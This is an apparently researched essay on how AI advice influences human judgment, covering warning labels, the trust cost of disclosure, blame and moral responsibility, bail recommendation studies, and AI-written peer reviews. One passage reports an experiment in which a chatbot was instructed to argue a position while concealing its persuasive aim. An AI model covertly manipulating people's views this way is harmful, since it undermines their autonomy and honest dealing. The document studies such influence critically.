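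The 48% figure may overstate the warnings' effect. When the researchers pooled the results in points instead of percentages, warnings removed about 2.1 points, or about a quarter of the average 8.4-point shift without a warning. That is closer to DiGiuseppe and Robison's figures. The two calculations weight the experiments differently, so neither percentage is clearly the right one. Some of the 8.4 points may also come from people drifting back from extreme first answers, which no warning could prevent.

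Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its aim. This group's attitudes shifted by 6.3 points, half as much as with the label alone. These participants were also more aware afterwards that somebody had tried to persuade them, but their attitudes still shifted, so people can recognise an attempt to persuade them and be persuaded by it.

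Stating the direction of the bias seems to have mattered in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment but not in Orchinik and Rand's. This may be because people resist when they suspect a motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison's vague message described an accident that AI companies try to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's general notice raised the possibility that somebody was using the AI to manipulate the reader. Also, people can soon tell which side a chatbot is arguing for. The slant of a summary is harder to see, so the manager might benefit more from knowing its direction.

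### Why the autocomplete warnings failed

These results seem to conflict with the autocomplete experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which warnings about the tool's bias did not reduce the shift in attitudes. The political experiments are evidence against explaining the conflict by saying that warnings work only against errors people can check, and not against opinions. In those experiments, warnings weakened the AI's influence on whether people thought a neighbourhood should have denser housing, which nobody can look up. Being able to check an answer also doesn't help much if people don't do it, as in Vicente and Matute's third experiment.

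The autocomplete team wondered whether warnings have to appear next to each suggestion. Placing them there might make them more effective, but placement doesn't explain the conflicting results, because Orchinik and Rand's notice and the warnings about partisan bias appeared only once, before the conversation. None of these experiments compared a single warning with one attached to every decision.

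The difference between reading and writing fits the results better. In a chat, the AI's argument is someone else's message, and the person can reply to it. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, warned participants used their replies to argue back, and in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions also reported more counterarguing. An autocomplete suggestion continues the writer's own sentence. The writer can ignore or delete it but has nobody to answer, and in the autocomplete experiments attitudes shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. The disclaimers that Röttger and colleagues tested also failed, with participants who were approving text written in their own name. This explanation is still a guess, since none of these experiments gave the same warning to both readers and writers.

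Some of the conflict may also be statistical. Autocomplete moved attitudes by almost half a point on a five-point scale. A warning as effective as the heavier one about partisan bias would have reduced that shift by about 0.14 of a point (28% of 0.5), which the experiment could easily have missed.

### What disclosure costs the person who discloses

The manager could also tell colleagues herself that an AI helped with her rating, but they would probably trust her less. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, gives some of the effects: students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their adverts disclosed AI use, and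 clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

Softer wording did not prevent the loss, even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output. Compulsory disclosure did not prevent it either. The loss was smaller among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, but it did not disappear.

Schilke and Reimann's 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, gives the example of a human resources manager who discloses that she shortlisted candidates with ChatGPT. Colleagues may feel that she has departed from the normal way of hiring, put in less effort, and presented a judgment that isn't really hers. In the experiments, disclosure lowered people's ratings on all three counts, and these lower ratings helped to explain the loss of trust.

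Staying silent carries a risk, because people lose even more trust when somebody else exposes their use of AI. But the risk matters only if exposure is likely. Suppose that disclosure costs the manager *d* units of trust, exposure costs *e* units, and the chance of exposure is *q*. Silence then costs her *q* × *e* on average, so it is the cheaper choice whenever

q < d / e

If being exposed for using AI does a person twice as much harm as disclosing it, staying silent is the better choice on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. A cover letter full of stock AI phrases may carry a real risk of exposure, but there is almost no risk in giving a rating of 6 that would have been an 8 without the AI, because nobody can tell from the rating that an AI affected it.

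This calculation applies only to influence she knows about. A manager who never noticed the summary's effect will leave it out in good faith, and colleagues may trust her rating more than one from a manager who noticed the same effect and reported it. Ober suggests that this penalty for noticing and reporting may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary, but for now employers who ask for disclosure are asking staff to give up some of their colleagues' trust.

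### What a label can still do

A label that doesn't reduce an AI's influence can still help other people check the decision. Suppose two managers each give a candidate a 6, and both note that they used the same AI summary. The head of department can see that she may not have two independent opinions, and she can ask a third person to rate the candidate from the CV alone. If the company later discovers that the summary tool underrates people who trained on the job, it can use the notes to find the ratings it needs to review.

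This works only if the note is specific. "AI-assisted" could mean that the manager used a spell checker or that she read a suggested score before opening the CV. A useful note would identify the AI output and record whether she saw it before forming a view.

More specific disclosure can also affect whom people hold to account. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for the campaign than those who saw only the AI label. The label alone did not make people judge the campaign more harshly.

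However, incomplete labelling can mislead people. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* cites earlier fact-checking research, which found that labelling some false news stories as false makes the unlabelled false ones seem more believable. The same could happen with hiring forms if some managers tick a box for AI use and others leave it blank. The blank forms would look like independent human judgments, even though some came from managers who read the summary and didn't notice its effect. If software recorded which managers opened the summary, the labels would not depend on what managers noticed or remember.

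## Who is responsible when advice has shaped a decision

A man comes to hospital with a cough and shortness of breath. Software has already added an AI-written note suggesting pneumonia to the top of his record. The doctor reads it, examines him, diagnoses pneumonia and sends him home with antibiotics. Without the note, she would have ordered a scan. The man has a blood clot in his lung, and he dies two days later. When the hospital asks how she reached her diagnosis, she says that the cough and a slight fever made her think of pneumonia, and she sincerely remembers the idea as her own.

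She is accountable for the diagnosis, but it is harder to say whether she is responsible for it, in the sense of deserving blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible in this sense only if she had enough control over the act (the control condition) and knew enough about what she was doing (the epistemic condition).

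The doctor seems to meet the control condition, since nobody forced the diagnosis on her and she could have ordered the scan. But a person can be free to choose differently while something she isn't thinking about determines her choice. The Greenfields analysts were free to reject everything their agent proposed, and a coin flip still determined most of their choices.

Unnoticed influence complicates the epistemic condition. The encyclopedia lists four things a person may need to be aware of: what she is doing, its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives. In its example, John presses a button he takes for a light switch and starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she breaks her arm. The doctor knows far more than John. She knows that she is diagnosing pneumonia and that a wrong diagnosis can kill. None of the four requires knowing where one's beliefs came from, so on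 a strict reading she meets the condition. But suppose her mistake was to rely on a suggestion she hadn't checked. If she never sensed the note's effect, she didn't know she was relying on it. The note may also have kept her from thinking of a clot, in which case she wasn't aware of the alternative that mattered.

The condition applies to what she knew when she made the diagnosis. If she knowingly took "pneumonia" from the note and forgot this a week later, forgetting does not excuse her, although it makes her explanation false. Absorbed influence of this kind damages accountability but does not change her responsibility. Her responsibility is in doubt only if she failed to notice the influence at the time. Unfortunately, she would give the hospital the same answer in both cases.

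### Where the blame could fall

One view is that the doctor remains fully responsible because she had the training, the authority and the means to check. People also blame each other for things they didn't have in mind at the time. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a babysitter forgets about a child's allergy and gives her the wrong food, and most of us would blame the babysitter. Rudy's *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* defends a theory that fits this reaction, in which a person can be to blame for ignorance she had the capacity to avoid. It is less clear that the doctor had that capacity. A babysitter can recall an allergy if she makes the effort, but the experiments on introspection give little reason to think that a doctor can detect a note's influence by trying harder. She could have ruled out a clot, though, and if a careful doctor would have ordered a scan for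 this patient whatever the note said, her failure to order one is enough to blame her.

A second view is that nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn create such a gap because the usual way of assigning responsibility fails for them. Normally, a manufacturer specifies how a machine will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. But if the machine changes its own rules through experience, the manufacturer can't predict what it will do and the operator can't control it, so neither can fairly be blamed.

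One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells. In a footnote he considers the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejects this only because the program was meant for places that have no expert. The dead man's hospital did have one, so the case falls outside Matthias's argument as he made it. The evidence on unattributed influence suggests that a responsibility gap can also open when an expert is present. She signs the diagnosis, but she has already read the program's answer and can't tell how much of her judgment came from it. She is then formally responsible for the diagnosis without having made the independent check that was supposed to justify giving her that responsibility.

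The hospital could compensate the patient's family, explain what happened and change its software even if no individual deserves blame. Matthias himself points out that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often shares the cost through taxes or insurance. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap need not be a problem if they do.

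Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries about the opposite outcome, in which someone is blamed but it is the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full, and they shut off pumps that the reactor needed. Managers had also put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

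The doctor had more control than those operators, since she could examine the patient and order any test. How well Elish's idea fits her depends on facts missing from her account of the diagnosis. Perhaps the hospital gave her six minutes per patient, or set up the software so that she couldn't open a record without seeing the note. If so, blaming her alone would hide decisions that other people made. Her false memory makes it more likely that she alone will be blamed, because she tells the inquiry that the idea was hers and nobody thinks to look at the software.

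This leads to the view that responsibility lies with whoever designed or deployed the tool, because they are better able than the doctor to meet the epistemic condition. The doctor can't tell whether a note influenced her in a particular case, but a hospital can find out how often its notes change diagnoses, and the manufacturer can measure how often they are wrong. Either could have arranged for the note to appear after she had entered her own view. Matthias has moved toward this view. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

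The manufacturer can reply, as Matthias anticipated in 2004, that it has done its part if it built the program as well as anybody could and told buyers about the limitations, and that a society that uses a risky but beneficial technology has accepted some errors. That is a fair answer to a complaint about the error rate but a poor one to a complaint about the note's position on the screen, which the manufacturer chose and could have changed. Holding one party responsible also need not make another less responsible. The hospital can be to blame for the layout and the doctor for skipping a scan that the symptoms called for.

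### Fault at an earlier point

Even if the doctor was unaware of the note's influence when she made the diagnosis, she may have been at fault earlier. John didn't know that his button started a treadmill, but he may have thrown away the manual or ignored a warning sign. Philosophers call an act that causes a person's later ignorance a "benighting act". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes "tracing" responsibility back to a time when the person did meet the conditions for it. Suppose the hospital had taught its doctors that reading the AI's note first can bias them, and had told them to write down their own diagnosis before opening it. If she ignored that instruction, we can blame her for ignoring it, and therefore for the error that resulted.

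The philosopher Michael Zimmerman has argued that tracing seldom finds anyone to blame. On his view, the doctor is to blame for ignoring the instruction only if she knew at the time that ignoring it was wrong. If she honestly thought it was pointless bureaucracy, we have to look for an earlier fault that explains why she thought so, and ask whether that fault was committed knowingly. The search ends only when we find somebody who knowingly did wrong, which may be rare. Rudy and others reject the premise that blame requires this knowledge and hold that it is enough if she could have known better.

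Philosophers also disagree about how precisely she must have foreseen the harm. Some require her to have foreseen the kind of event that happened (a missed clot), while others require only that she could have expected some harm in general. The second view suits this case better, because no doctor could predict which note would mislead her. But it makes blame depend on what doctors can reasonably know about AI's influence on them, and most of the evidence is recent. A hospital that knows about this evidence has less excuse than a doctor who hasn't been told about it.

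The argument from earlier fault also holds only if an effective precaution exists. At Greenfields, forming a view before the agent spoke did not remove the agent's influence. A doctor who writes down her own diagnosis first, and still drifts towards the AI's, has done what anyone could ask of her. It is reasonable to require her to take precautions, but no one could meet a duty not to be open to influence.

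### Whether the source matters if the person agrees

All of this may seem irrelevant if the doctor understood the case for pneumonia and agreed with it. Doctors get most of their ideas from teachers, textbooks and colleagues, and nobody thinks that makes their diagnoses any less their own.

Philosophers distinguish between deferring to someone and being convinced by their reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) illustrate the difference with two cases in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. When a physicist says that there are more than four phases of matter, most people believe it because a physicist said so. When a friend says that a downhill mountain bike is a bad choice for a flat five-mile commute, listeners can see for themselves that this is true, so the friend's expertise hardly matters. Someone convinced in this way relies on their own assessment, which makes the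 source of the reasons much less important.

The source of the reasons still matters somewhat, because whoever supplies them also decides which ones to leave out. The doctor might check every point in the note and find that the patient has a cough, a fever and noisy lungs. If the note doesn't mention that he took a long flight last week, she can agree with all of it and never consider a clot. Her agreement makes the reasons for pneumonia her own, but it doesn't mean she weighed pneumonia against the alternatives.

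Landes and colleagues also tested whether people respond to an AI's reasons. In one experiment, 663 UK adults considered an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 or to a stranger online for $300. They moved a slider between the selfish and the generous option, talked to an AI about other problems, and then got its advice to take the selfish option. One group saw sensible reasons for the advice, another saw a neutral restatement of the dilemma instead of reasons, and a third saw absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated.

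The sensible reasons were no more persuasive than the recommendation alone. Across those two groups, answers moved 8.4 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. The absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. In an earlier experiment with 490 people, an AI that had just recommended interpretive dance and potted plants to someone with lazy teammates was as persuasive about the dilemma as one that had given helpful advice. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it.

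That conclusion goes a little further than the results. The main reason to sell the laptop online is the extra $100, and the neutral restatement mentioned both prices. A participant who read "sell it for more money" could have thought of that reason herself and found it convincing. The experiment shows that the AI's reasons had no measurable added effect, but participants may still have considered their own reasons.

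A second experiment had the same result with a less familiar dilemma. In *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) returned to the bridge version of the trolley problem from their earlier study. They gave 1,269 Americans advice for or against pushing the stranger, with or without ChatGPT's argument. The last column of the table shows the flip rate.

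| Named adviser | Argument shown? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The flip rate was slightly higher without the argument for both advisers, though the differences could be due to chance. Krügel and colleagues suggest that a moral dilemma is a burden and that people accept any advice that relieves them of it. As in their earlier study, they analysed only people who could correctly name the adviser and the advice, which weakens both studies.

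They also suspect that people justify their choice afterwards. Participants who had followed the advice gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor, but they found identical advice more plausible when it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, for advice that included an argument). Perhaps they needed a reason for having followed a chatbot, and plausibility was the only one left. A simpler explanation is that the comparison includes only people who followed the advice, and someone who doesn't respect chatbots will follow one only if its advice seems plausible, which would produce the same pattern without anyone rationalising.

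The evidence is mixed, since *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, the moral-judgment study mentioned earlier, found that AI answers had little influence unless they came with reasoning. All of these experiments also used lay people and moral questions, whereas a doctor has training that lets her test a medical argument. Still, the experiments weaken one defence she might offer, that she can give good reasons for her diagnosis. Those reasons may not be what convinced her, since she might have accepted the word "pneumonia" on its own and still been able to recite them afterwards.

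### How people assign blame

In practice, who gets blamed depends on how people such as jurors, employers and journalists judge responsibility. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI assistant that only gave warnings, by voice or by making the steering wheel vibrate. Participants rated their agreement that the driver and the assistant were responsible, from −100 to 100. When the car crashed, having the assistant switched on lowered the driver's rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47, but the driver still got much more of the blame. When the driver avoided a crash, the assistant's rating rose by 137 points and matched the driver's, so the AI got more credit for success than blame for failure. Participants gave these ratings even though they described the assistant as a tool.

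In a follow-up with 194 people, an ordinary warning device replaced the AI, and participants did not blame the device for a crash. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with AI but not with simple tools. The evidence that people don't blame the device is good, but the evidence that a simple tool leaves the driver's responsibility unchanged is weaker. Participants also rated drivers as less responsible when an ordinary device was switched on, by 17 points (margin of error 6 to 29), although this difference was not significant in the researchers' main statistical model. Any working warning system may therefore reduce the blame people place on the driver, whether or not it uses AI.

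*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021) reports that people blamed an AI's supervisor more when the AI worked under supervision than when it was fully autonomous, and blamed everyone else connected with it less. A hospital that describes its software as "doctor-supervised" may be moving blame towards its doctors, much as Elish would predict.

Medical cases show that blame also depends on whether the human agreed with the machine. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in the brain. When the case description did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient, compared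 with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. Only a third sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed and participants were told how often the AI was wrong when it reported nothing abnormal.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, a follow-up by Bernstein's team, asked 282 people to judge a similar case. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice and reached the same wrong conclusion. Jurors seem to judge a radiologist less harshly for signs of independent thought, even when the patient is no better off. The doctor's situation is closer to one in which the AI also missed the problem, and it is unknown whether a second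 review would help a radiologist in that case (AJMC, 2026).

Other experiments compare doctors who accept an AI's advice with doctors who reject it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the common legal worry that doctors who follow unusual AI advice expose themselves to lawsuits. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,202 Americans and extended it to 1,358 German lay people and 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts use juries. All participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

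American participants rated the doctor's decision most reasonable when the doctor accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose (5.45 out of 7) and least reasonable when the doctor rejected that advice (4.74). When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting its advice got similar ratings (5.16 and 5.03). The German groups showed a similar pattern. Although the patient always came to harm, none of the three groups rated following the AI as clearly less reasonable than ignoring it.

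In nearly all of these experiments, participants are told that an AI was involved, and usually what it recommended, which limits what the results can show about unattributed influence. The people judging the doctor in the pneumonia case would know neither. The best available guess about their reaction comes from Bernstein's control group, who heard nothing about AI, because jurors can't distinguish a case in which nobody mentions the AI from one without any. In that group 56% sided with the patient, against 50% when the AI had made the same mistake. With about 260 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. The drop to 33% among people who also learned the AI's error rate is less likely to be. A doctor who has forgotten the note can't tell a jury that the software was wrong too, or how often it is wrong, so she may lose a useful defence, and nobody will blame the software's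 maker.

### Whether advised people feel less responsible

There is much less evidence about how responsible people feel for decisions they make after receiving advice. In the die-rolling experiment by Leib and colleagues, people took most of the responsibility themselves whether the advice came from an AI or a human. The comparison shows that AI advice doesn't reduce people's sense of responsibility more than human advice does, but not whether either kind makes them feel less responsible than they would have without advice.

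Krügel and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that people take advice to escape the burden of a dilemma, which implies that they would feel less responsible afterwards. But the researchers inferred this explanation from people following advice that came without reasons, and did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Tsuchiya and Baba found that presenting AI advisers as more human-like increased participants' sense of agency in some tasks. A sense of agency is the feeling of being in charge of a decision, which a person can have without feeling that she would deserve the blame.

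In a direct test, researchers would randomly give some people advice and others none, then ask both groups how responsible they feel for the result. They should also ask the people who received advice whether it changed their decision, because a group average could hide the most important cases, people who feel fully responsible for a judgment that an AI largely determined.

### Whether accountability reduces reliance

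One remedy is to make people answer for their decisions, in the hope that they will examine the AI's advice more carefully. Psychologists have found that people who expect to justify a decision tend to analyse information more critically, but also tend to choose whatever their audience will most easily accept. This could lead them to follow an algorithm's advice because it can look objective.

In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked 410 online workers to estimate the value of a house as if they owned it. Half needed the figure to decide whether to sell. The others had to report it on a loan application for a loan officer to review. Each participant then got advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and the advised value was always 6% below the participant's first estimate.

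Among participants who had no information about the algorithm's accuracy, those reporting to a lender, who had more to answer for, gave its advice more weight (0.72) than those deciding whether to sell (0.53). Caution alone doesn't explain this result. Accepting a lower figure is the cautious choice on a loan application, but the participants reporting to a lender gave the estate agent's equally low estimate a weight of only 0.58. In a supplementary experiment on the loan application, participants whose goal was to be objective showed a stronger preference for the algorithm over the human than those whose goal was to be accurate.

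The effect nearly disappeared when participants learned that 90% of the algorithm's estimates were accurate, with weights of 0.65 for selling and 0.70 for reporting. The same information about the human agent raised the weight from 0.58 to 0.79 among people reporting to a lender. Aghazadeh and colleagues think that people under scrutiny notice the 10% of errors and hold them against an algorithm more than against a person.

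One experiment with an imaginary house is weak evidence for a general rule. The researchers had not predicted the difference between 0.53 and 0.72, and the two tasks differed in more than accountability. The loan application also made participants only slightly more concerned about justifying their use of the advice (3.82 out of 7, compared with 3.44 for those deciding whether to sell). Real accountability, with a career or a lawsuit at stake, could have a larger effect or a different one.

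Research on blame gives some reason to expect that accountability will increase reliance on AI. A doctor who has read this research would conclude that rejecting an AI's advice is risky if the AI turns out to be right, and that accepting it rarely looks worse than rejecting it. If she follows the advice, she can cite it to defend her decision, as a judge can cite an official risk score. A hospital that holds her accountable only for whether her diagnosis was reasonable may therefore encourage her to adopt the AI's diagnosis.

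Accountability might work better if the hospital required her to record her diagnosis before she opened the note and, if she then changed her mind, to say why. The AI can't supply that record, so she would have a reason to examine the patient first, and an inquiry could compare her two diagnoses without relying on her memory.

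## Evidence from courts, workplaces and documented cases

Few workplaces ask people to record their own judgment before they see an AI's, which limits what anyone can learn from real decisions. Court and company files have some advantages over experiments, because the stakes are real and the people deciding have often used the same tool for months or years. But the files usually contain only the final decision. If a judge hears that a defendant is low-risk and releases him, nothing in the file shows what she would have done without that information.

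Researchers therefore look for events, such as clerical errors, that changed the advice without changing the cases. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports that Bushway, Owens and Piehl used such errors in 2012 to study sentencing guidelines. Officials had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence, and their mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed.

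### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a change in the law to study bail decisions in Kentucky. A bail decision sets the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. In Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours of the person's arrival at the jail, describes the case, and gets a decision within minutes. During the period Albright studied, March 2011 to June 2013, officers could also give the judge a risk level, which they calculated from a checklist mostly about the defendant's criminal record. Up to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high.

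In June 2011, a new law began recommending "lenient bail", meaning release without a payment, for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". Judges could already ask for the risk level, and the law did not change how officers calculated it. If recommendations affect decisions only by giving judges information about risk, this one should have had no effect.

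Albright compared low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation, across about 131,000 cases. Lenient bail became 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%.

A second comparison used the cut-off between 13 and 14 points. Defendants just above and just below it are much alike, but only those with 13 points or fewer got the recommendation. After the law changed, being just below the cut-off raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points. The effect was already 6.5 percentage points before the change, partly because judges were stricter with anyone labelled "high risk", so the recommendation accounts for the remaining 6.2. Only 16% of defendants with 14 points got lenient bail, so this is an increase of about 40%.

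There is a complication, because the law also made judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could come from judges who were hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label made a difference of 9.9 points there after the law and 7.9 points before it, which suggests that judges had already used the risk level in 7.9/9.9 = 80% of cases. The other 20% would add a fifth of the label's effect, *L*, to the measured figure:

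effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × L

*L* is at most 6.5/0.8 = 8.1 percentage points, so the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or roughly 30–40%. The rate also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%, among people arrested for minor offences who had no points on the risk score. Judges could see without a label that these defendants were low-risk.

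Albright's explanation is that recommendations change who gets the blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the public sees a mistake. If she keeps someone in jail who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. In Albright's model, a judge grants lenient bail when

chance of misconduct × cost of blame < chance that money bail means jail × cost of jailing the person

Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, for which the judge would receive 10 units of blame, and a 50% chance of staying in jail if she sets money bail, which would be a loss of 3 units for her. Her expected loss is 2 units with lenient bail and 1.5 with money bail, so she sets money bail. If following the legislature's recommendation would reduce the blame for misconduct to 6 units, her expected loss with lenient bail falls to 1.2 and she grants it, even though her opinion of the defendant hasn't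 changed.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. The court data don't record what judges thought or what officers told them on the phone. Albright has good evidence that the recommendation did more than convey a prediction, but judges may have done what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to give a reason. Albright is more cautious in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website than in the April 2025 paper, no longer mentioning liability and referring only to "changing the cost of certain decisions".

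*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and went back to normal soon afterwards. This gives some support to the blame theory, although a judge who wanted to look tough before an election might detain more of these defendants even without an algorithm.

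If Albright is right, much of the influence in Kentucky was attributed. A recommendation protects a judge only if she can point to it, so she has good reason to mention it when a decision goes wrong. The analysts in the Greenfields trial had less reason to mention the agent, because saying "the agent suggested it" would have weakened their case for a statistical method.

The people who set the threshold are easy to overlook. Kentucky judges had been granting lenient bail in 32% of cases, but the legislature chose a cut-off that led to a recommendation of lenient bail in 90%. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The legislature made this choice in a public law, but a software company could make a similar one in a settings file.

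### A randomised trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw an algorithm's advice in half of first hearings, which researchers chose at random. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age, charge and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or release without payment.

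*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found little overall effect in the early data. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) later analyzed 1,891 cases and found that judges agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often when they could see its recommendation (the margin of error runs from roughly 2 to 10 points). The table uses counts from the 2024 version of that paper.

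| The tool recommended | Judge set cash bail without seeing the recommendation | Judge set cash bail after seeing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) | +8 points |
| Release without payment | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) | −3 points |

The two differences add up to about 12 points, a rough counterpart to the flip rate. It is rough because the two rows contain different kinds of cases and the margin of error runs from about 3 to 20 points. Even so, the total is far below the 72 points at Greenfields.

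The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), describes larger shifts for some defendants. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without payment when the tool was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the others got bail of $500 or less.

Later outcomes were similar with and without the tool. With it, 28% of people faced a new criminal charge or arrest, compared with 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly. Danser and colleagues suspect that the tool was poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones, and that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. A county that monitored only these outcomes would have missed that the tool changed the terms on which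 some people could leave jail.

The tool did not make the judges' decisions more accurate either. Accuracy is hard to measure because when a judge sets cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues got around this by comparing the two randomised groups. They also calculated that both the tool alone and Llama 3, an open-source language model given the same facts, would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges did. Judges were therefore probably right not to follow the tool more closely, although the data don't show that they were good at choosing which recommendations to reject.

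The trial could have missed the judges' gradual learning from the tool, because the same judges handled hearings with and without it. If months of seeing its scores had taught them to assess defendants as it does, they would have done so in both kinds of hearing, and comparing the two would not have revealed the effect. The researchers report evidence against carry-over from one case to the next, but slow learning would be harder to detect. Glickman and Sharot's participants shifted toward a biased algorithm's judgments after only a few dozen experimental trials with it.

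Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the wider research and concluded that algorithmic aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's larger effect may be due to the authority of a state law. Albright cites other evidence that removing a recommendation can matter. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration officers released people half as often after their software stopped recommending release, though the software's predictions changed at the same time.

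These results count against the idea that professionals follow whatever a machine suggests, but they are less reassuring about chatbots. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, most of the tools in use are built on older statistical methods. These tools give a judge a score or a label, usually on a kind of decision she has made many times before. The Greenfields agent instead gave its analysts arguments about an unfamiliar problem, often before they had a view.

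Neither the Kentucky nor the Wisconsin researchers compared the tool's effect on judges with what judges said about it, so it is unknown how aware the judges were of its influence.

### Traces in peer reviews and speech

Another way to look for AI's influence is to search for its writing style. In late 2025, Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that AI had written some reviews of his submission to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), he asked for help on social media, and Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, offered to check.

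Pangram classified 21% of the conference's reviews, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated and found some sign of AI in more than half. To test its software, the company ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022. The software mislabeled about one in 1,000 as lightly AI-edited and none as fully AI-generated. Pangram has a commercial interest in the result, but ordinary false positives can't explain the 21%. The software also missed some reviews that were clearly AI-written, according to *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*.

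The test on old reviews has a weakness, because people's language may have changed since. Yakura and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied more than a million hours of speech and found that people used words typical of ChatGPT more often after its release in November 2022. They conclude that people have internalised the chatbot's vocabulary. If the same is happening in writing, some reviewers may now write more like a chatbot than anyone did in 2022, and a detector could more often flag reviews they wrote themselves.

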